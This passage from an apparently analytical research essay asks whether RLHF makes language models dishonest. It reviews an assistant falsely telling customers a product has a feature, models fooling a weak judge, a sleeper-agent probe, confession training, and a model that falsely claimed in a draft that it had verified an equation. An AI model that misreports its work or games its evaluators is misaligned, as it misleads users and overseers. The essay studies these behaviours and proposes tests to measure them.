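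When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated pipeline on 86.4%. If a recognition test misjudged 13.6% of errors in each direction, it would measure a true recognition rate of 30% as 35% and leave a rate of 50% unchanged. Because the gap would be smaller, telling the two rates apart would take roughly twice as many errors.

The benchmark tests finished models, and the pressure to lie comes from the prompt. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples, but this doesn't show whether feedback training changed that rate. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty to design decisions and fine-tuning. Running the benchmark on a copy of each model saved before feedback training would directly test the effect of that training.

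Neutral questions may not reveal that a model knows its errors are wrong if it repeats its falsehoods whenever someone asks. In 2025, Anthropic compared honesty techniques on models that generate statements they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception worked best. Either could make the recognition test more sensitive, as long as the researcher applies it to both the starting and trained models.

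### A shopping assistant that had the facts

*Machine Bullshit* compares a model's beliefs with its claims before and after RLHF. The assistant helps a customer choose among three products and can see a table of their features that the customer can't. The trained models came from *RLHS*, in which another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and picked the better of two conversations without being able to check claims about the features.

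The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one, the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked the feature, and in the third the table didn't specify. A separate language model sorted the assistant's statements into positive, negative and uncertain claims. To measure the assistant's belief, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it assigned to the first token of each possible answer.

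After RLHF, the assistant claimed far more often that the feature was present, whatever the table stated. The last column gives the *N* at which best-of-*N* sampling from the untrained model would produce the same rate of positive claims, if the customer always preferred them.

| Model | Product information | Positive claims before RLHF | Positive claims after RLHF | *N* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
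| Llama-3-8b | Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-8b | Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 9.1 |
| Llama-2-7b | Not specified | 22.3% | 79.1% | 6.2 |
| Llama-2-7b | Feature absent | 18.8% | 70.9% | 5.9 |

For each model, nearly the same *N* accounts for both increases, so selection for good news could have produced them from replies the untrained model already gave. The calculation assumes that all scenarios of one kind started at the same rate. If their rates varied, *N* would have to be larger. The calculation also fits less well when the feature was present. An *N* of six or more would bring truthful positive claims to almost 100%, but the trained models reached 97.8% and 94.5%. Mistakes in sorting the claims could explain some of that difference.

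The result favors untargeted growth in errors. Selective removal would leave the relative odds of accepted answers unchanged, and the customer could refute neither an honest "no" nor a false "yes". Yet when the feature was absent, Llama-3-8b went from one false "yes" for every five correct denials to more than two and a half for every correct denial. The customer seems to have preferred good news, so training replaced correct answers with errors that scored higher. This explanation does not require the policy to respond to what the customer could check.

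The researchers report that the models' beliefs stayed largely intact, and conclude that RLHF made the assistant less committed to reporting the truth without making it more confused. The model can read in its prompt that the feature is absent, so it presumably recognizes nearly all its false claims about absent features, whether or not a rater would catch them. Because both fractions start close to 100%, the recognition test can't distinguish removal from relocation in this case.

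*Machine Bullshit* also measures how far claims depart from beliefs, with an index equal to 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). Selection alone can raise it by about this much without changing the model's weights or beliefs. Suppose a model believes half of a set of statements at 90% and the other half at 10%, and asserts 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The correlation is 0.6 and the index is 0.4. If a rater who always prefers assertions picks the best of eight replies for each statement, the selected replies assert nearly all of the first group and 83% of the second. The correlation falls to 0.3 and the index rises to 0.7.

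A best-of-*N* control on the untrained model, matched to the trained model on customer satisfaction, would distinguish these possibilities. If the selected replies contained as many false claims as the trained model's replies and had a similar index, selection would be enough to explain the published change. If they contained far fewer, training must have done something more than selection.

Even then, the control wouldn't show that the model places its errors strategically. Researchers could test that by telling the trained assistant that the customer can see the feature table. If its false claims became rare, the assistant would be responding to whether the customer can check them. *RLHS* varied whether the customer could see the price, so researchers could also compare the assistant's false claims about price in those two cases.

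In the same paper, models gave more truthful advice if they received feedback after the simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out. But these models came from separate training runs, so filtering could explain the difference.

### Errors that strong models can't recognize

On coding tasks, where the prompt doesn't contain the answer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did little better than guessing at telling its own wrongly accepted programs from correct ones. Zhang found nearly the same for another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, which rated the correct program higher 64% of the time.

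Even this weak result may overstate how well the models recognized their errors. For 85% of DeepSeek's wrong programs and 78% of MiMo's, the sample contained no correct program for the same task, so the models may have been recognizing tasks with weak tests rather than faults in particular programs.

Zhang also had each model judge the other's programs. All four combinations scored between 59% and 64%, so there was no clear sign that either model was easier on its own work. The errors seem to have been hard for both models to see.

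If a model recognizes few of its uncaught errors, most of them are probably honest mistakes, or reading the code isn't enough to bring out what the model knows. Either way, the result doesn't show what training did, because Zhang didn't test earlier versions of these two models. A low fraction of recognized errors could still be useful in a before-and-after test if the model recognized many more of its caught errors, since the fraction would then rise sharply if training moved those errors to where they go uncaught.

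### Reading internal states

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. It could in principle find knowledge that the model doesn't reveal when asked. Wen and colleagues tried probes on the models from their human-rater study.

Wen and colleagues adapted a method previously tested on a *sleeper agent*, a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The original method records the activations for a "yes" and a "no" answer to whether the assistant is helpful, and uses the difference between them as a direction for bad behavior. On the sleeper agent, it ranked a flawed program above a sound one 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result, which was little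 better than chance on their own trained model.

The sleeper agent's trigger switches it between two modes, so a probe may detect the switch instead of the errors. A model after ordinary feedback training may not have such a switch. It may also not know which of its answers are wrong, in which case there would be nothing to detect. The negative result therefore shows only that one kind of probe failed to detect awareness of the errors, and the model may still have been aware of them.

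A positive result would also be hard to interpret. Zhang points out that a probe's score can rise during reinforcement learning because training selects outputs the starting model already produced. Suppose a probe for dishonesty fires on 5% of correct answers, 10% of caught errors and 60% of uncaught errors. On the earlier hard prompt, filtering changes the percentages of these three kinds of output from 5/75/20 to 20/0/80. The probe then fires on 20% of outputs before filtering and 49% after, although the network hasn't changed.

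Researchers can avoid this by running the probe on the starting model's accepted outputs, or by passing the same fixed texts through both networks. Zhang cites work in which directions for certain concepts barely moved during reinforcement learning, and other work that read a program's correctness from the internal states of models with no such training. Both findings suggest that some of the relevant knowledge exists before feedback training, but they don't show how often the starting model makes the errors in question.

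A model's probabilities for its own outputs are more directly useful, because growth is a change in probability. Zhang used the larger test suite to separate wrongly accepted programs from correct ones, then measured whether training had raised the probability of the wrong ones more. After matching programs by length, Zhang found no difference above 0.001 to 0.0024 natural-log units per token in the DeepSeek and Llama models from the leaky-tests experiment. Over a 100-token program, the upper figure changes the odds by about 27%, so the measurement rules out only large growth.

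### Training models to report their own faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report its own faults. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers compare the method to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep its reward for the bad behavior.

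Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unreported is larger, because the model did not break its instructions in every case. If it broke them in 40% of cases, for example, 11% of its violations would have gone unreported.

OpenAI trained the model using a weak judge, which the model could fool, to grade both its answers and its confessions. The weak judge's approval of the answers rose, while their accuracy, as graded by a stronger judge, fell. Removing caught errors can't by itself explain the fall in accuracy unless the weak judge also rejected correct answers, so the errors it missed probably became more common relative to correct answers. During the same training, the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

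The apparent rise in the recognized fraction of uncaught errors toward 100% does not establish relocation, because the training rewarded the model for admitting faults. It may have learned to report errors that it could already recognize at the start. A model that confessed to everything would also reach 100%, so researchers need to measure the rate of false confessions. To use confessions as a recognition test, they would need to give copies of the starting and trained models the same confession training and then compare their reports on each prompt.

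Confessions also miss errors that the model doesn't recognize. OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. On that evidence, confessions could help a developer find only the errors that the model recognizes.

The discussion of *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that when a model reports that its answer is fine, verifying the report is as hard as checking the answer. It accepts that confession training can bring out faults that people would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. OpenAI's case depends on a similar assumption, that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge.

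The objection is strongest for errors with checkability near zero, because the confession judge probably can't detect them either, so the model would get as much reward for staying silent as for confessing. Researchers could test this by planting faults of known checkability that the model has been shown to recognize. If the model confessed only to the faults the judge could verify, its confessions would themselves show strategic placement.

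### Claims of work that raters can't see

Some errors are false statements about what the model did. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which the model edited a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified when it hadn't. A rater can detect this by checking the draft against the record of the model's actions, but not from the draft alone.

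When a false claim is about the model's own actions, a researcher doesn't need to measure belief, because the record shows what the model did and the model can usually see that record while it writes. But this makes the recognition test weak again. If the model can recognize nearly all such claims as false, caught or uncaught, then moving errors to where they won't be caught doesn't change the fraction it recognizes.

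All three mechanisms could produce the sentence in the draft. People often write that they have verified a result, and a model that learned from their text may write the same thing before any feedback training. Raters who see only the draft would leave such claims in place while removing more visible faults, and if they prefer drafts that report a verification, the claims would become more common. A strategic policy would make such claims mainly where no one reads the record.

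Neither a single incident nor a high rate of false claims in the released model can distinguish these cases. Comparing that rate with the starting model's on the same tasks would show whether false claims had become more common relative to honest reports. Researchers could then tell both models, on half of the tasks, that a reviewer will read the full record of their actions. If only the released model made fewer false claims on those tasks, that would be evidence that training had taught it to respond to what the reviewer can check.
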